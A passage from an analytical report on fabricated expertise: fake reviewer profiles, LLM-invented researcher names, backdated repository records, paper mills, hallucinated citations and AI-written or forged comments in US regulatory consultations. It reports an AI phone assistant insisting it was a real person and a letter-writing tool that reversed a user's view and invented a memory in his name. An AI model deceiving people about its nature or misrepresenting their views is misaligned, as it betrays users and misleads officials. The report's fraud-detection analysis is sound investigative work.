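The 94 profiles are only those that investigators found. Shah told Retraction Watch that, based on experience with AI conferences, about one reviewer profile in 200 could be fake. At ICLR 2026, which had 18,054 reviewers, that rate would mean about 90 impostors writing about 380 reviews at the average workload, far fewer than the 15,899 reviews that Pangram flagged. But impostors focus on the papers they want accepted, whereas lazy reviewers use AI on whichever papers the conference assigns them. Shah also said that OpenReview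 had blocked all 94 profiles before they could do real damage.

Shah and colleagues recommend remedies such as closer checks on who wrote a reviewer's past papers. OpenReview has already adopted several of their recommendations, though Shah and colleagues do not specify which. Shah sits on OpenReview's board, ran ICML's test and is one of Kim's co-authors, so much of the best evidence on false and AI-written reviews comes from one small circle. To their credit, OpenReview and ICML published results that embarrassed them.

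Confirming every reviewer's identity would still leave some reviews open to corruption. In November 2025 a bug in OpenReview exposed the names of authors, reviewers and area chairs for more than 10,000 ICLR submissions. According to ICLR, outsiders then harassed reviewers and offered them bribes, and some authors may have tried to collude with the people judging their work. The organisers restored every review to its state before the discussion period and gave each paper a new area chair.

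## Invented authors, paper mills and the methods that detect them

The false reviewers on OpenReview used the identities of real researchers, any of whom could have noticed and objected. An invented author has no real counterpart who could object, but LLMs tend to invent the same people repeatedly. Brzozowski and Chung (2026) used this tendency in *The Ghost Couple* to trace invented experts across the web and into scholarly databases.

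Brzozowski and colleagues discovered the pattern by accident while examining models trained on text written by Claude. They kept finding a "Dr. Elena Rodriguez" in five unrelated subjects, and a web search for the name led to the larger investigation.

### Names that models repeat

Brzozowski and Chung began by asking LLMs for fictional experts and counting the names. They gave 30 prompts to each of nine versions of Claude, ten of OpenAI's GPT and one of Google's Gemini. Each prompt asked for a single expert, such as a marine biologist or an AI researcher. They also asked many of the models for pairs of experts, and some for trios.

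| Model | Favourite name | Share of single-expert answers | Usual partner, and share of answers with both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Elena Vasquez | about 67% | Marcus Chen, 23% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Aris Thorne | 93% | Lena Petrova, 37% |
| GPT (highest rate for any version) | Elara Voss | 23% | none |

With only 30 prompts, each answer changes the result by more than three percentage points. If 20 of 30 answers name Vasquez, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 49% to 81%. Brzozowski and Chung give the share of answers naming Vasquez as 66%, 67% and 73% in different places. The first two are 20 out of 30 rounded down and up, but 73% would be 22 out of 30. These discrepancies don't undermine the main finding, because a model choosing freely among all plausible names would hardly ever pick the same one in half its answers.

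The evidence that names come in pairs is more mixed. When Brzozowski and Chung asked Sonnet 4 for two experts, Vasquez appeared in 60% of the answers and Chen in 30%. If the model chose the names independently, they would appear together in 18% of answers. They did so in 23%, which is only one or two answers more. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, however, Vasquez appeared in six answers, including all three that named Chen. That would happen by chance about once in 200 times.

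Newer versions of Claude mostly use the names less. Brzozowski and Chung call this active suppression by the developer, but a change in training data could have had the same effect.

They then searched the web for the names, separately and together. The joint searches are more informative because many real people are called Marcus Chen. One site listed Vasquez, Chen and an "Amara Okonkwo" as its faculty, with a portrait in which a quill pen floated above Vasquez's desk. A therapy practice in Toronto listed Vasquez among its staff, whose photographs came from a stock-photo library. Such details are much better evidence of invention than the names. Some people may publish invented endorsements unknowingly, because certain website templates include placeholder testimonials from "Elena Vasquez" that site owners can forget to replace.

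Brzozowski and Chung's search for Vasquez and Chen found 515 pages, 460 of which had both names in the title or description. These counts can't be used to estimate how common invented experts are, because the search was only for those two names.

Real people also have these names. Brzozowski and Chung treated a person as invented only if they could find nobody of that name in the stated field at the stated institution, and they admit that they may still have misclassified some real researchers. A familiar name is only a reason to check. "Michael Chen", the name of the Acutus reporter, also appears among the co-authors on one of the suspicious profiles they found, but the name is so common that the match proves nothing. A real Elena Vasquez who comments on an AI rule could now face undeserved suspicion.

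An operator can also defeat the method by choosing the names instead of leaving that to the model. Brzozowski warns that the method may soon stop identifying which model wrote a text, because the names are spreading across the web and into every developer's training data (reported in Maiberg, 2026, *The AI ‘Ghosts’ Contaminating Academic Publishing*).

### A research group and 1,655 records

On ResearchGate, a site where researchers post papers and profiles, Brzozowski and Chung found 436 publication records under these names. One group belonged to the profile of "Mei-Lin Zhang" at Covenant University in Nigeria, which by May 2026 listed 35 papers with no citations. Zhang was the last author on all of them, a position that usually goes to the head of a research group. The subjects included software security, oil refining, farming and medical imaging. Vasquez and Thorne, the most common names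 from two rival companies' models, were both among the co-authors and appeared together on a paper about farmers' access to markets.

Brzozowski and Chung call this a synthetic research group. There is a strong case that the co-authors are invented, but it is less clear whether Zhang is. ResearchGate had verified the profile through a university email address, so Zhang may be a real person who padded a publication list with invented co-authors. As on OpenReview, the address shows only that someone had access to it.

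They searched Zenodo, a free repository run by the physics laboratory CERN, by journal instead of by name. They used two journal titles that had appeared on suspect papers, *Journal of Functional Materials* and *Journal of Computer Engineering*. Crossref, a large registry of scholarly publications, lists no journal under either exact title. The search returned 1,661 records. Six were genuine papers from a journal with a similar name, and the other 1,655 listed journals that do not exist.

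All 1,655 had a digital object identifier (DOI), a permanent code that links to a document's online record. The record shows that somebody registered the item, when they did so and where to find it, but not that the author or journal exists, that anyone reviewed the work, or that the work is true. Anyone with a free Zenodo account can create a DOI. Readers may still take one as a sign of a properly published paper, because reputable journals routinely give their articles DOIs.

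The registration time is what gave these records away. Whoever uploads a paper to Zenodo types in its publication date, but the server of DataCite, the agency that registers Zenodo's DOIs, records the time of registration, and the uploader cannot change it. The records claimed publication between 2020 and 2023. DataCite had registered 99% of them in March and April 2026. Uploads had run at one or two a month until the end of 2025, then jumped to 991 in March and 666 in April. (Those two months add up to 1,657, slightly more than the total, which is another small slip.)

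An innocent explanation for the late registration of these 1,655 records is very unlikely. Researchers often deposit a paper years after a journal published it, so late registration alone does not prove backdating. But a genuine deposit normally links to the publisher's version, and none of these records did. The journal also does not exist, and the records were uploaded at a rate of about 27 a day.

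The evidence that the authors are invented is weaker. Vasquez appears on only 77 of the 1,655 records, under 5%, and the other frequent names did not stand out when Brzozowski and Chung tested the models. They describe all the records as "ghost-authored" because the journals and dates are false. They also point out that Vasquez was the most frequent author in a collection they gathered without searching for that name. This supports their claim less than it seems to, because the journal titles they used to build the collection came from papers they had found through such names.

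The records had apparently done little damage by May 2026. Semantic Scholar, an academic search engine, had indexed none of them, and Brzozowski and Chung found no real papers that cited them. But other databases copy DataCite's records automatically, so these could still spread. In a dispute about AI safety, someone could use a backdated record to claim that they had published a warning or a test result before a model's release. Anyone who doubts the claim can check the registration time in DataCite's public records.

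### An invented founder with a service to sell

404 Media's *Company Offering ‘100% Human-Written, Never AI’ Medical Research Is Entirely AI* describes Research Gold, a website that offered to write literature reviews and manuscripts for medical researchers. In August 2026 the site presented Elena Vasquez as its founder and lead methodologist, with twelve years' experience in combining evidence on heart disease and infections. The reporter could find no trace of Vasquez or seven supposed colleagues outside the site, and their portraits looked AI-generated.

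Another page listed real methodologists, with the same photographs as their LinkedIn profiles. One of them, Jenny Berrio, said she had no connection with the company and had never agreed to appear. Research Gold was therefore using both invented and impersonated experts, and a customer who checked only the impersonated ones would have found genuine careers.

The reporter asked for a review of "the impact of blogging on ages 0-5". An apparently AI-written reply pointed out that children that young are not really readers, offered two better versions of the question, and later quoted $1,900. A customer could easily have taken this for expertise, because a competent methodologist would have raised the same points. An AI assistant called Sarah insisted on the phone that it was a real person.

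Research Gold took down the page with the real methodologists soon after the reporter spoke to Berrio, and removed Vasquez after the story came out. 404 Media had seen no evidence that credible researchers used the service, so the case shows an attempt to sell synthetic expertise, but not that any of it reached a journal. Maiberg also mentions a more political use of the name, in a false Facebook rumour from January 2026 that a hospital had fired Alex Pretti, a nurse whom US Border Patrol agents had killed. The rumour attributed this claim to an executive director called Dr. Elena Vasquez.

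### How paper mills work

A paper mill is a business that produces and sells fraudulent papers, authorships or reviews. The people named on its papers are mostly real, but they pay to sign work they did not do, so the authorship is false, and often the data are too.

Mills keep costs down by writing from templates, changing the gene, disease or drug and leaving the surrounding sentences much the same. They may sell a whole manuscript to an existing team or sell individual places in the author list, sometimes after a journal has accepted the paper. *A call for research to address the threat of paper mills* cites one mill whose 450 papers carried the names of more than 800 scholars from 300 universities. Some mills also sell citations to the papers they have produced.

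To get past journals, a mill may submit one manuscript to several at once. Some journals let authors suggest reviewers, and *Journal of Global Health's GUidelines for Authors on Requesting and DIsclosing changes* warns that the suggested reviewers may be members of the mill using fictitious email addresses. Mills may also bribe editors. They can be quite open in approaching customers. In August 2026 the computer scientist Richard Fateman received an unsolicited offer of co-authorship on papers bound for prestigious journals. According to Retraction Watch's *A company named Springer that isn’t the publisher is offering authorship* (2026), the offer came from a business that uses the Springer name but has no connection with the well-known publisher.

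Nobody knows how much paper mills produce. Estimates of their share of manuscripts submitted to journals range from 2% to 46%. Publishers do find mill papers in bulk. In October 2026 alone, the journal *Bioengineered* retracted 119 papers during investigations into suspected mill activity and other problems (Retraction Watch, *Bioengineered retracts 119 more papers as investigation continues*, 2026).

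Policymakers rely on papers from paper mills. Retraction Watch's *Paper mill studies get cited by clinical guidelines, policy docs and more* (2026) describes an analysis of nearly 2,000 papers linked to one suspected mill. The analysis found that patents, clinical guidelines and policy documents frequently cited them. Medicine has a long tradition of grading evidence, so if officials there miss such papers, officials working on AI would probably miss them too.

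### Clues in phrases, pictures and relationships

Some mills copy a genuine paper and use software to replace words with synonyms so that plagiarism checkers will not recognise it. The software also replaces technical terms, which produces what investigators call tortured phrases. "Artificial intelligence" can become "counterfeit consciousness", which no specialist would write. Searching for a list of these phrases is fast and makes few mistakes, but an LLM can paraphrase a paper without producing them, so the method will probably find fewer new mill papers than old ones.

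Richardson, Hong and colleagues applied this and several other methods in *The entities enabling scientific fraud at scale are large, resilient, and growing*, a 2025 study in *PNAS*. They looked at nearly 20,000 conferences whose papers the engineering society IEEE had published since 2003. At 183 of them, papers with tortured phrases were significantly more common than chance would explain, and at least seven conference series had the problem every year they ran. This is the part of the study closest to AI research, because IEEE conferences cover a lot of computing.

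Reused images are harder to explain away, because if two papers report different experiments but contain the same photograph of cells, at least one of them must misdescribe it. Richardson and colleagues took reports of such duplicates from PubPeer, a website where readers comment on published papers, and linked every pair of papers that shared an image. They found 2,213 papers connected in 20 large clusters. Papers that shared images also tended to come out at about the same time and from the same publishers, as one would expect if a mill had produced them in batches. Journals had retracted only 34% of the papers in these clusters. The method is of little use in AI safety, where most figures are charts that software draws from data.

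Publication records can also help identify suspicious editors. The journal *PLOS ONE* names the editor who handled each paper, so Richardson and colleagues could compare the number of retracted papers each of its 18,329 editors had accepted with the number expected by chance. They did the same for papers that readers had criticised on PubPeer, and looked for authors who sent their work unusually often to the suspicious editors. This flagged 45 editors, 0.25% of the total, who had handled 1.3% of the journal's papers but 30.2% of those it later retracted. The journal retracted about 6% of the papers these editors handled and about 0.2% of the rest.

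Richardson and colleagues selected many of the editors because of their retractions, which explains part of that contrast. An editor could also accept many bad papers through carelessness rather than corruption. Better evidence of coordination comes from a group based in four countries and active between 2020 and 2023, whose members sent most of their own papers to one another. *PLOS ONE* has retracted more than half of the papers this group accepted, with nearly identical notices about authorship, competing interests and peer review.

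They also followed a broker called the Academic Research and Development Association (ARDA), which advertised journals where it could guarantee publication. Its list grew from 14 journals in January 2018 to 86 in March 2024. The citation database Scopus covered 39 of ARDA's journals in 2020 and later dropped 13 of them (33%), compared with 0.5% of all its active journals. Some articles didn't fit the journal they appeared in, such as one about roasting hazelnuts in a journal on HIV care. ARDA replaced dropped journals with new ones, and when a mill can do this easily, a blacklist of journals will soon be out of date.

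Author lists can also help detect paper mills. People who buy places on the same paper have often never worked together, and *Identifying fabricated networks within authorship-for-sale enterprises* looks for the unnatural collaborations this creates. The approach does not depend on a paper's wording, so a better LLM would not defeat it. But newcomers and people from outside universities also lack a normal history of collaboration, and AI safety has many of both.

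Richardson and colleagues estimate that the number of suspected paper mill articles doubles every 1.5 years, while the total number of papers doubles every 15 years. Some of that growth may reflect more people looking for fraud. The trend was well under way before ChatGPT, so LLMs did not create the industry, although they make fake papers cheaper to produce.

### How many flagged papers would be genuine

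Text classifiers can detect subtler patterns than a list of phrases can. In *Machine learning based screening of potential paper mill publications in cancer research* (*BMJ*, 2026), Scancar, Byrne and colleagues trained the language model BERT on the titles and abstracts of 2,202 retracted mill papers and an equal number of papers they presumed genuine. The model then flagged 261,245 (9.87%) of 2,647,471 cancer papers published from 1999 to 2024. The share flagged each year rose from about 1% in the early 2000s to more than 15% in the early 2020s, and among the top tenth of journals by impact factor it passed 10% in 2022.

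The number of flagged papers that are genuine depends on the classifier's error rates and on the proportion of all papers that come from mills, which nobody knows. In one test, Scancar and colleagues' classifier caught 239 of 276 mill papers and wrongly flagged 12 of 275 presumed genuine ones (4.4%). In a larger test on papers from a different source, it caught 2,698 of 3,094 mill papers and wrongly flagged 27 of 3,100 presumed genuine ones (0.9%). Here is what each pair of error rates would mean for 10,000 papers.

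| Error rates from | Base rate | Mill papers flagged | Genuine papers flagged | Share of flagged papers that are genuine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller test | 1% | 87 | 432 | 83% |
| Smaller test | 10% | 866 | 393 | 31% |
| Larger test | 1% | 87 | 86 | 50% |
| Larger test | 10% | 872 | 78 | 8% |

Scancar and colleagues estimate that about 30% of flagged papers would be genuine at a base rate of 10%, which matches the smaller test. A journal that rejected every flagged paper could therefore be wrong about as few as one in twelve of them or as many as five in six.

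The base rate can be estimated from the same figures as (*q* − *f*) / (*d* − *f*), where *q* is the share of papers flagged, *d* is the detection rate and *f* is the false positive rate. With 9.87% of cancer papers flagged, this gives 6.7% using the smaller test and 10.4% using the larger one. The base rate could be 1% only if the classifier wrongly flagged about 9% of genuine papers.

That is plausible because the presumed genuine papers were not typical. Scancar and colleagues took them mainly from four leading journals, Nordic institutions and highly cited work in Taiwan, where they expected few mill papers. A classifier may easily distinguish these from mill papers and still misclassify ordinary papers in ordinary journals. However, their classifier flagged only about 1% of papers from the early 2000s, so its false positive rate on those papers can't be much higher than that.

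The effect on researchers in China is a particular worry, since the classifier flagged 36% of cancer papers from Chinese institutions. Scancar and colleagues tested too few genuine Chinese papers to tell how often it flags them wrongly. They are somewhat reassured that 90% of the mill papers it missed also came from China, compared with 47% of all the papers in the two tests. But half of the test papers were presumed genuine and came mostly from elsewhere, so about nine in ten of the mill papers were probably Chinese. The classifier therefore seems to have missed Chinese mill papers at roughly the same rate as other mill papers.

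Three journals are trying the classifier on new submissions. Their staff do not treat a flag as proof of fraud, and they reject a paper only after finding serious problems by other means.

### References to papers that do not exist

LLMs invent papers as readily as they invent people. Guillaume Cabanac, a computer scientist who studies fabricated research, was notified in 2026 that a dental journal had cited one of his publications, but he did not recognise it. Naddaf and Quill explain in *The growing problem of hallucinated citations*, an analysis for *Nature*, that the title only resembled that of a preprint he had posted in 2021. Citing a paper that an expert never wrote in effect impersonates that expert.

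Topaz, Roguin and Gupta (2026) measured fabricated references in medicine in *Fabricated citations*, a letter in *The Lancet*. They checked the 97.1 million references that carried an identifier from PubMed, the main index of biomedical research, in 2.5 million open-access papers published since January 2023. Software compared each reference with the record for its identifier, an LLM filtered out mismatches that were only formatting differences, and the team's system searched four databases for the remaining references. It found 4,046 references to papers that do not exist, in 2,810 papers. The proportion of papers containing such a reference rose from about one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025, and to one in 277 among papers from 1 January to 18 February 2026.

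Three reviewers checked a sample and found that 91% of the references the system flagged as fabricated were. This is a share of flagged references, so it needs no correction for the base rate. The team did not measure how many fabricated references the system missed, which may be a lot. The audit also skipped the 23% of references without a PubMed identifier. These were mostly to websites, books and reports, but some may have been fabricated, since a nonexistent paper has no genuine identifier. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) drew on four collections of papers and arrived at a far higher figure. It estimated about 147,000 hallucinated citations for 2025 alone, according to *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026), which compares the two audits.

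AI research also contains invalid references. *GHOSTCITE* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) checked 2.2 million references in 56,381 papers from eight leading conferences and journals in AI and computer security. Software flagged 2,530 references, and 16 people spent about a month examining them. Only 739 (29%) were invalid. The share of papers with at least one invalid reference was 1.61% in 2025, up from an average of 0.89% in the previous five years. The earlier figure shows that LLMs are not the only cause, since people have always miscopied references. In language research, *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) found nearly 300 affected papers at three conferences in 2024 and 2025, half of them at the most recent one.

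Such audits can greatly overcount fabricated references. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors* (2026) examined 50 survey papers about LLMs, and its first version put the rate of fabricated references at 17%. Most of these were errors in how the software had extracted and classified the references, and the corrected rate was 0.14%. In *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), an audit of research on computing education, manual checks confirmed only 30 of 464 suspicious references. When fabricated references are this rare, even a low error rate can produce more false positives than real cases.

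A fabricated reference proves that nobody read that source, but it is weak evidence that the author is invented or the paper fraudulent. Of the papers that Topaz and colleagues identified, 91% had only one or two fabricated references. Topaz told Bove (2026), in *AI hallucinations are infiltrating expert work*, that he began the audit after a journal queried a reference that an AI tool had added to his own manuscript while polishing it. Other cases look more deliberate. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) describes 11 papers in one surgical journal, on subjects from gene editing to gut bacteria, with the same two core authors and 15 fabricated references.

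Peer review rarely catches any of this. In Xu and colleagues' survey of 94 researchers, 77% of the reviewers said they did not check references thoroughly. Journals are also slow to act, and 98.4% of the affected papers had not been retracted by the time of Topaz's audit.

Looking up the references is still one of the better checks available to an official reviewing many comments on an AI rule. It takes minutes and, unlike an AI-text detector, does not penalise anyone's style. It would give more false alarms in AI safety than in medicine, because safety researchers often cite blog posts, company reports and web pages that scholarly databases do not cover. It may also soon lose its value. In late November 2026, the headline of Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2026) suggested that hallucinated references "may be a thing of the past". If LLMs stop inventing sources, a synthetic comment could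 cite only real papers and still misdescribe their findings.

### The lack of documented cases in AI safety

None of these investigations documents a paper-mill product or an invented author on AI safety. This is only mildly reassuring, because none was designed to find one. Scancar and colleagues screened cancer research, and Brzozowski and Chung searched for names and journals regardless of subject.

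AI safety may attract few mill papers. A mill's customers want publications that a university or hospital will count towards promotion, usually in an indexed journal, and they favour fields where data are easy to fake and reviewers are scarce. Much AI safety research appears as preprints, company reports and blog posts, which count less towards promotion. Conference papers do count, though, and tortured phrases in papers from IEEE conferences show that computing is affected too.

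Inventing an author requires no such market. Someone who wants a policymaker to believe that a safeguard works, or that it fails, could put an invented researcher's report on Zenodo for free and cite its DOI in a comment. One could look for such reports with Brzozowski and Chung's method, asking current models to invent AI safety researchers and then searching repositories and consultation records for the names that recur. For each match, one would still have to check whether a real person has that name and job.

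A classifier like Scancar and colleagues' would be less useful. Suppose a repository held 5,000 papers on AI safety, five of them from a mill. Even with the lower of the two false positive rates, the classifier would catch about four of the five and wrongly flag about 44 genuine papers. A few people could check all 48 by hand in a week or two, but a funder or regulator who ignored all flagged work would discard eleven genuine papers for every one from a mill.

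## Fake commentators in regulatory consultations and the press

An invented researcher with a report on Zenodo can try to reach decision-makers through a public consultation, which is open to anyone. In the United States, a federal agency must review every comment it receives on a draft rule. According to Brookings' *How to effectively comment on* (2018), a guide for the public, regulators must base the rule on the law, facts and analysis, including evidence of its costs and benefits, rather than on popularity. They may deal with similar comments, such as identical form letters, as a group.

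The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which oversees American nuclear plants, gives the public much the same advice. Its *Tips for Submitting Effective Comments* explains that "one well supported comment is often more influential than a thousand form letters". The NRC also asks people to mention any relevant credentials and support their claims with data or expert opinion.

If officials follow this advice, a fake expert could influence them far more than a fake crowd. Twenty thousand letters complaining that a rule costs too much should have very little effect, because they all make the same argument. But a single comment from a supposed specialist, reporting that a safety test misses half of the dangerous behaviour it is meant to detect, might change a rule on AI if nobody checks the claim.

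The number of comments still provides some information. The Regulatory Review's *Democracy, Rulemaking, and Outpourings of Comments* defends mass comments, arguing that genuine ones usually give reasons as well as a yes or no. Using someone else's wording is a poor reason to dismiss them, since companies also pay professionals to draft their comments. Elected politicians also sometimes make the final decision, and they consider public opinion regardless of the guidance.

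### Twenty thousand emails about gas heaters

The South Coast Air Quality Management District regulates air quality for more than 17 million people in and around Los Angeles, and its board includes elected politicians. In June 2025 the board considered two rules that would have charged manufacturers a fee for each gas furnace or water heater they sold, and set rising sales targets for electric ones. Agency staff estimated that the rules would prevent about 2,500 early deaths. The agency received more than 20,000 emails opposing the rules, although an agenda item usually attracts fewer than ten comments. The board rejected the rules by 7 votes to 5.

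Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, a reprint of a Los Angeles Times investigation from February 2026, traced the emails to CiviClick. Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, had hired the Washington company, which advertised itself as "the first and best AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform". Klink is also a partner in a lobbying firm whose clients include the owner of Southern California Gas, which opposed the rules. He did not answer questions about who paid for the campaign.

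CiviClick's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, said the company had contacted more than half a million people from its own database. If each of the 20,000 emails came from a different person, about one in 25 of those contacted wrote, a response rate that a genuine campaign might achieve.

The agency's staff had other grounds for suspicion. One email thanked the executive officer, Wayne Nastri, for opposing a rule that his own agency had written. Several came from a single CiviClick address but appeared to be from different people. Neither proves forgery, because real supporters do send letters they have barely read, and an advocacy platform may send all its users' letters from one address. Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI* reports that the agency also examined language patterns and metadata but never definitively concluded that AI had written the emails.

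Takemura reports in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* that Clevinger told both the Los Angeles Times and Canary Media that CiviClick had not used AI in this campaign, while confirming that it offers clients AI tools for personalising messages. Dylan Plummer of the Sierra Club, an environmental group that supported the rules, is highly sceptical of the denial. The company's advertising shows only that it could have used AI.

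Whether an LLM wrote the emails is also separate from whether the people named on them had agreed. A campaign could have an LLM write every letter and get permission for each one, or forge thousands of signatures on a human-written template.

This distinction disappeared as the story spread. When California's legislature considered a bill on AI and public participation, associations of cities and counties wrote in support that a consultant had used AI tools to generate the 20,000 emails. They also wrote that "many" people had disowned theirs when the agency checked, although only three are known to have done so. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1159* (2026), an official analysis of the bill, quotes their letter.

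### What five replies can show

Those three denials came from a small check by the agency. Its staff contacted 172 people whose names were on the emails and asked whether they had sent or authorised them. Only five replied. Two confirmed their emails, and three said they knew nothing about them.

Five cases are too few to estimate how many emails in the whole batch were forged. Three out of five is 60%, which would mean 12,000 forged emails, but the 95% confidence interval would run from about 15% to 95% even if the five had been a random sample.

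The 167 people who did not answer are a bigger problem. Someone who learns that a stranger has used their name has a strong reason to write back, while someone who did send the email may see no need to. But if some names were invented or some addresses were dead, nobody could have replied to disown those emails. Very different rates of forgery could therefore have produced the same five replies.

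| Emails sent without permission, out of 172 | Replies from people who had not agreed | Replies from people who had agreed |
|---|---|---|
| 17 (10%) | 3 of 17 (18%) | 2 of 155 (1.3%) |
| 103 (60%) | 3 of 103 (2.9%) | 2 of 69 (2.9%) |
| 163 (95%) | 3 of 163 (1.8%) | 2 of 9 (22%) |

It is also unclear from accounts of the check how the agency chose the 172 emails. If it picked the most suspicious ones, they would not represent the rest. A person may also press a button on a campaign page, forget about it, and later honestly deny having written.

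Three denials are still a good reason to investigate, since using even one person's name without permission is wrong. To estimate the rate to within about five percentage points, the agency would need answers from a random sample of roughly 400 people. Nearly everyone it chose would have to respond, so it would probably have to telephone them. Nastri told the board in March 2026 that the agency was considering a more "aggressive" check.

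### Whether the emails changed the vote

Two of the seven members who voted against the rules would have had to switch sides for them to pass. People inside the agency told the Los Angeles Times that the emails almost certainly influenced the decision, and their view deserves some weight because they know the board. Klink said the platform had "made the ultimate difference", but that statement appeared in a sponsored magazine article, and a consultant has good reason to claim a victory.

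The board was also under a lot of other pressure. In the weeks before the vote, the federal prosecutor for the region warned that any ban or penalty on gas appliances would face a legal challenge. A federal appeals court had already struck down Berkeley's ban on natural gas in new buildings. By Klink's count, almost 40 local governments and almost 100 business and community groups opposed the rules. About 250 people joined the meeting in person or online, and many opponents worried about cost.

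One member, V. Manuel Perez, publicly explained his no vote. In *Supervisor V. Manuel Perez Stands with Local Policymakers in the Coachella Valley* (Office of Supervisor V. Manuel Perez, 2025), he objected to the financial burden on homeowners and small businesses, raised concerns about the electrical grid, and noted that no city council in the Coachella Valley supported the rules. The emails may have made the cost argument more pressing to him, but he could have reached the same view without reading any of them. The opposition from local governments was not entirely spontaneous, since Takemura reports that the gas company and its allies had encouraged mayors and other officials to speak out.

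The experiment on state legislators counted replies but did not track votes, so it cannot show whether the emails changed the board's vote. The board's own records would be better evidence. Investigators could ask how each member intended to vote before the emails arrived, who read them, and whether staff briefings mentioned how many there were.

A similar campaign took place in the San Francisco Bay Area, where the air regulator was considering a rule that would eventually phase out gas water heaters in 2.8 million homes. The regulator received letters urging it to study the economic effects further. In spring 2026 its staff recommended a year's delay, whereas the South Coast board voted its rules down. Green (2026), in *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI*, reports that at least 85 of the letters came from a software company that uses AI. The Bay Area Council, a business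 group, had paid for them. Lobbying records show that the oil company Chevron, a member of the council, gave it about $150,000 in the second quarter of the year. The council did not answer Green's question about what the money was for.

The San Francisco Chronicle found ten people who said they had never sent the comments submitted in their names. "This was forged," one told the paper. The staff might have recommended a delay anyway, and outsiders again cannot tell whether AI wrote the letters. Still, 85 letters is a small number, so a campaign can raise this concern without flooding an agency.

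CiviClick has faced complaints elsewhere too. In North Carolina, two county commissioners replied to emails supporting a gas pipeline, then learned that the constituents named as senders had not sent them. This makes it less likely that everyone who denied sending an email in the South Coast case had forgotten, but it gives no basis for estimating how many of the 20,000 emails were false.

### False comments before and after LLMs

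Fraud in consultations predates LLMs and has happened on a much larger scale. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telecommunications, proposed repealing its net neutrality rules, which required internet providers to treat all traffic alike. Antell (2026) recalls in *I Typed ‘Block the Merger.’ AI Revised it to ‘Drop Your Opposition.’* that nearly 18 million of the 22 million comments the FCC received were fake.

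The figure comes from an investigation by New York's attorney general. *Pro democracy groups and leaders urge federal agencies not to silence public*, from the campaign group Free Press, emphasises the investigation's finding that the broadband industry secretly funded millions of comments against net neutrality rules. That campaign accounted for about 8.5 million of the fake comments. But about 9.3 million fake comments supported net neutrality, and one college student submitted most of them using software that made up names and addresses.

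The industry's campaign hired marketing companies to recruit real supporters, and those companies invented most of the responses. The attorney general found no evidence that the broadband companies knew this. Whoever paid for a campaign like the one at South Coast might also not know whether its supporters were real.

Antell concludes from the FCC's repeal of the rules that the industry's plan worked. But the FCC had proposed the repeal before any of the comments arrived, so the repeal is weak evidence that they influenced the decision.

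Max Weiss, then a student at Harvard, tested whether an LLM could do the same job with original text. In October 2019 Weiss used GPT-2, an early model from OpenAI, to write comments on Idaho's proposed changes to Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. Software submitted 1,001 of them through the federal government's website, more than half of the 1,810 comments received. Weiss then told the agency which comments were fake so that it could discard them.

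In *Deepfake Bot Submissions to Federal Public Comment Websites Cannot Be Distinguished from Human Submissions* (2019), Weiss reports that ordinary readers who tried to tell comments written by GPT-2 from human ones were right about half the time, no better than guessing. The website accepted the GPT-2 comments, but the study could not show whether they would have changed the decision. The comments imitated members of the public, who need no credentials, so the study did not test whether GPT-2 could pass for a specialist in health policy.

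The advance over 2017 was that the text varied more. Officials can group a million identical letters and answer them once, but software that looks for matching sentences will not group letters that an LLM has worded differently.

### Real people with an AI's opinions

Checking that each commenter exists and agreed to write would have exposed most of the 2017 fraud, but it would not have helped with the letter that Antell nearly sent in August 2026. Antell, who checks archive footage for documentaries, had visited the website of Neighbors for Strong Communities. The group was urging Californians to write to the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, who was suing to stop Paramount from buying Warner Bros. Discovery.

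The site invited visitors to describe a time when they had struggled to find work, and offered to turn their answer into a personal letter. Antell opposed the merger and typed a single sentence thanking Bonta for working to block it. The software produced a letter in Antell's name that asked Bonta to drop the case and described a painful memory of unemployment that Antell had never mentioned.

Tanner Kelly, a founder of both the group and the AI company that handles its letters, calls the letters "AI-assisted" and says the software helps people tell their own stories. The site does let people review a letter before sending it. Antell opposes the merger and describes only one visit, and we can't tell from the account how many people sent letters they hadn't read. But if Bonta's office later phoned someone who did send such a letter, it would reach a real Californian who remembered sending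 it.

A campaign could offer the same service to specialists. A website might ask a professor for their field and a few publications, then draft a technical comment on an AI bill that supported the campaign's position. A professor who signed it after skimming it would pass any identity check, and the legislature would receive the campaign's judgement under the professor's name and credentials.

AI can also help people express a view they do hold. In Britain, a service called Objector searches planning applications for grounds to object, ranks them by likely impact, and writes letters and speeches. The couple who designed it had spent hundreds of hours opposing an application near their home. The California committee's analysis lists it among services that could overwhelm officials, but also notes that AI can help people with disabilities take part. Objector may help a resident find the relevant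 planning rule and make a better argument than they would alone, but the resident still has to read the letter and agree with it.

### Investigations and new laws in California

Twenty-two state and local officials asked California's attorney general and four district attorneys to investigate the South Coast and Bay Area campaigns, according to Sierra Club's *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026). Astroturfing is organised advocacy presented as the independent views of unconnected people. Takemura reported in mid-March 2026 that no formal investigation had begun. No findings appear to have followed, so it remains unclear who paid for the South Coast campaign, how many people agreed to the emails sent in their names, and whether anyone broke the law.

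The legislature moved faster. AB 1736, signed in July, bars organisations that employ lobbyists from creating a false impression of public support or opposition. According to the California Assembly's summary, it also bars them from writing to state officials under a fake identity or using someone's name without permission. SB 1159 became law on 30 September. Its text (GovBuddy, *SB 1159*, 2026) prohibits anyone from knowingly using AI to pretend that a human took part in a government process. People may still use AI for their own comments, provided they do not send far more than a person ordinarily would.

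These laws apply quite differently to the four forms of misleading expertise.

| Form | SB 1159 | AB 1736 |
|---|---|---|
| Invented expert | Prohibited if someone knowingly uses AI to create the pretence | Prohibited for lobbyists' employers writing to state officials |
| Impersonated expert | Prohibited if someone knowingly uses AI to create the pretence | Prohibited for lobbyists' employers writing to state officials |
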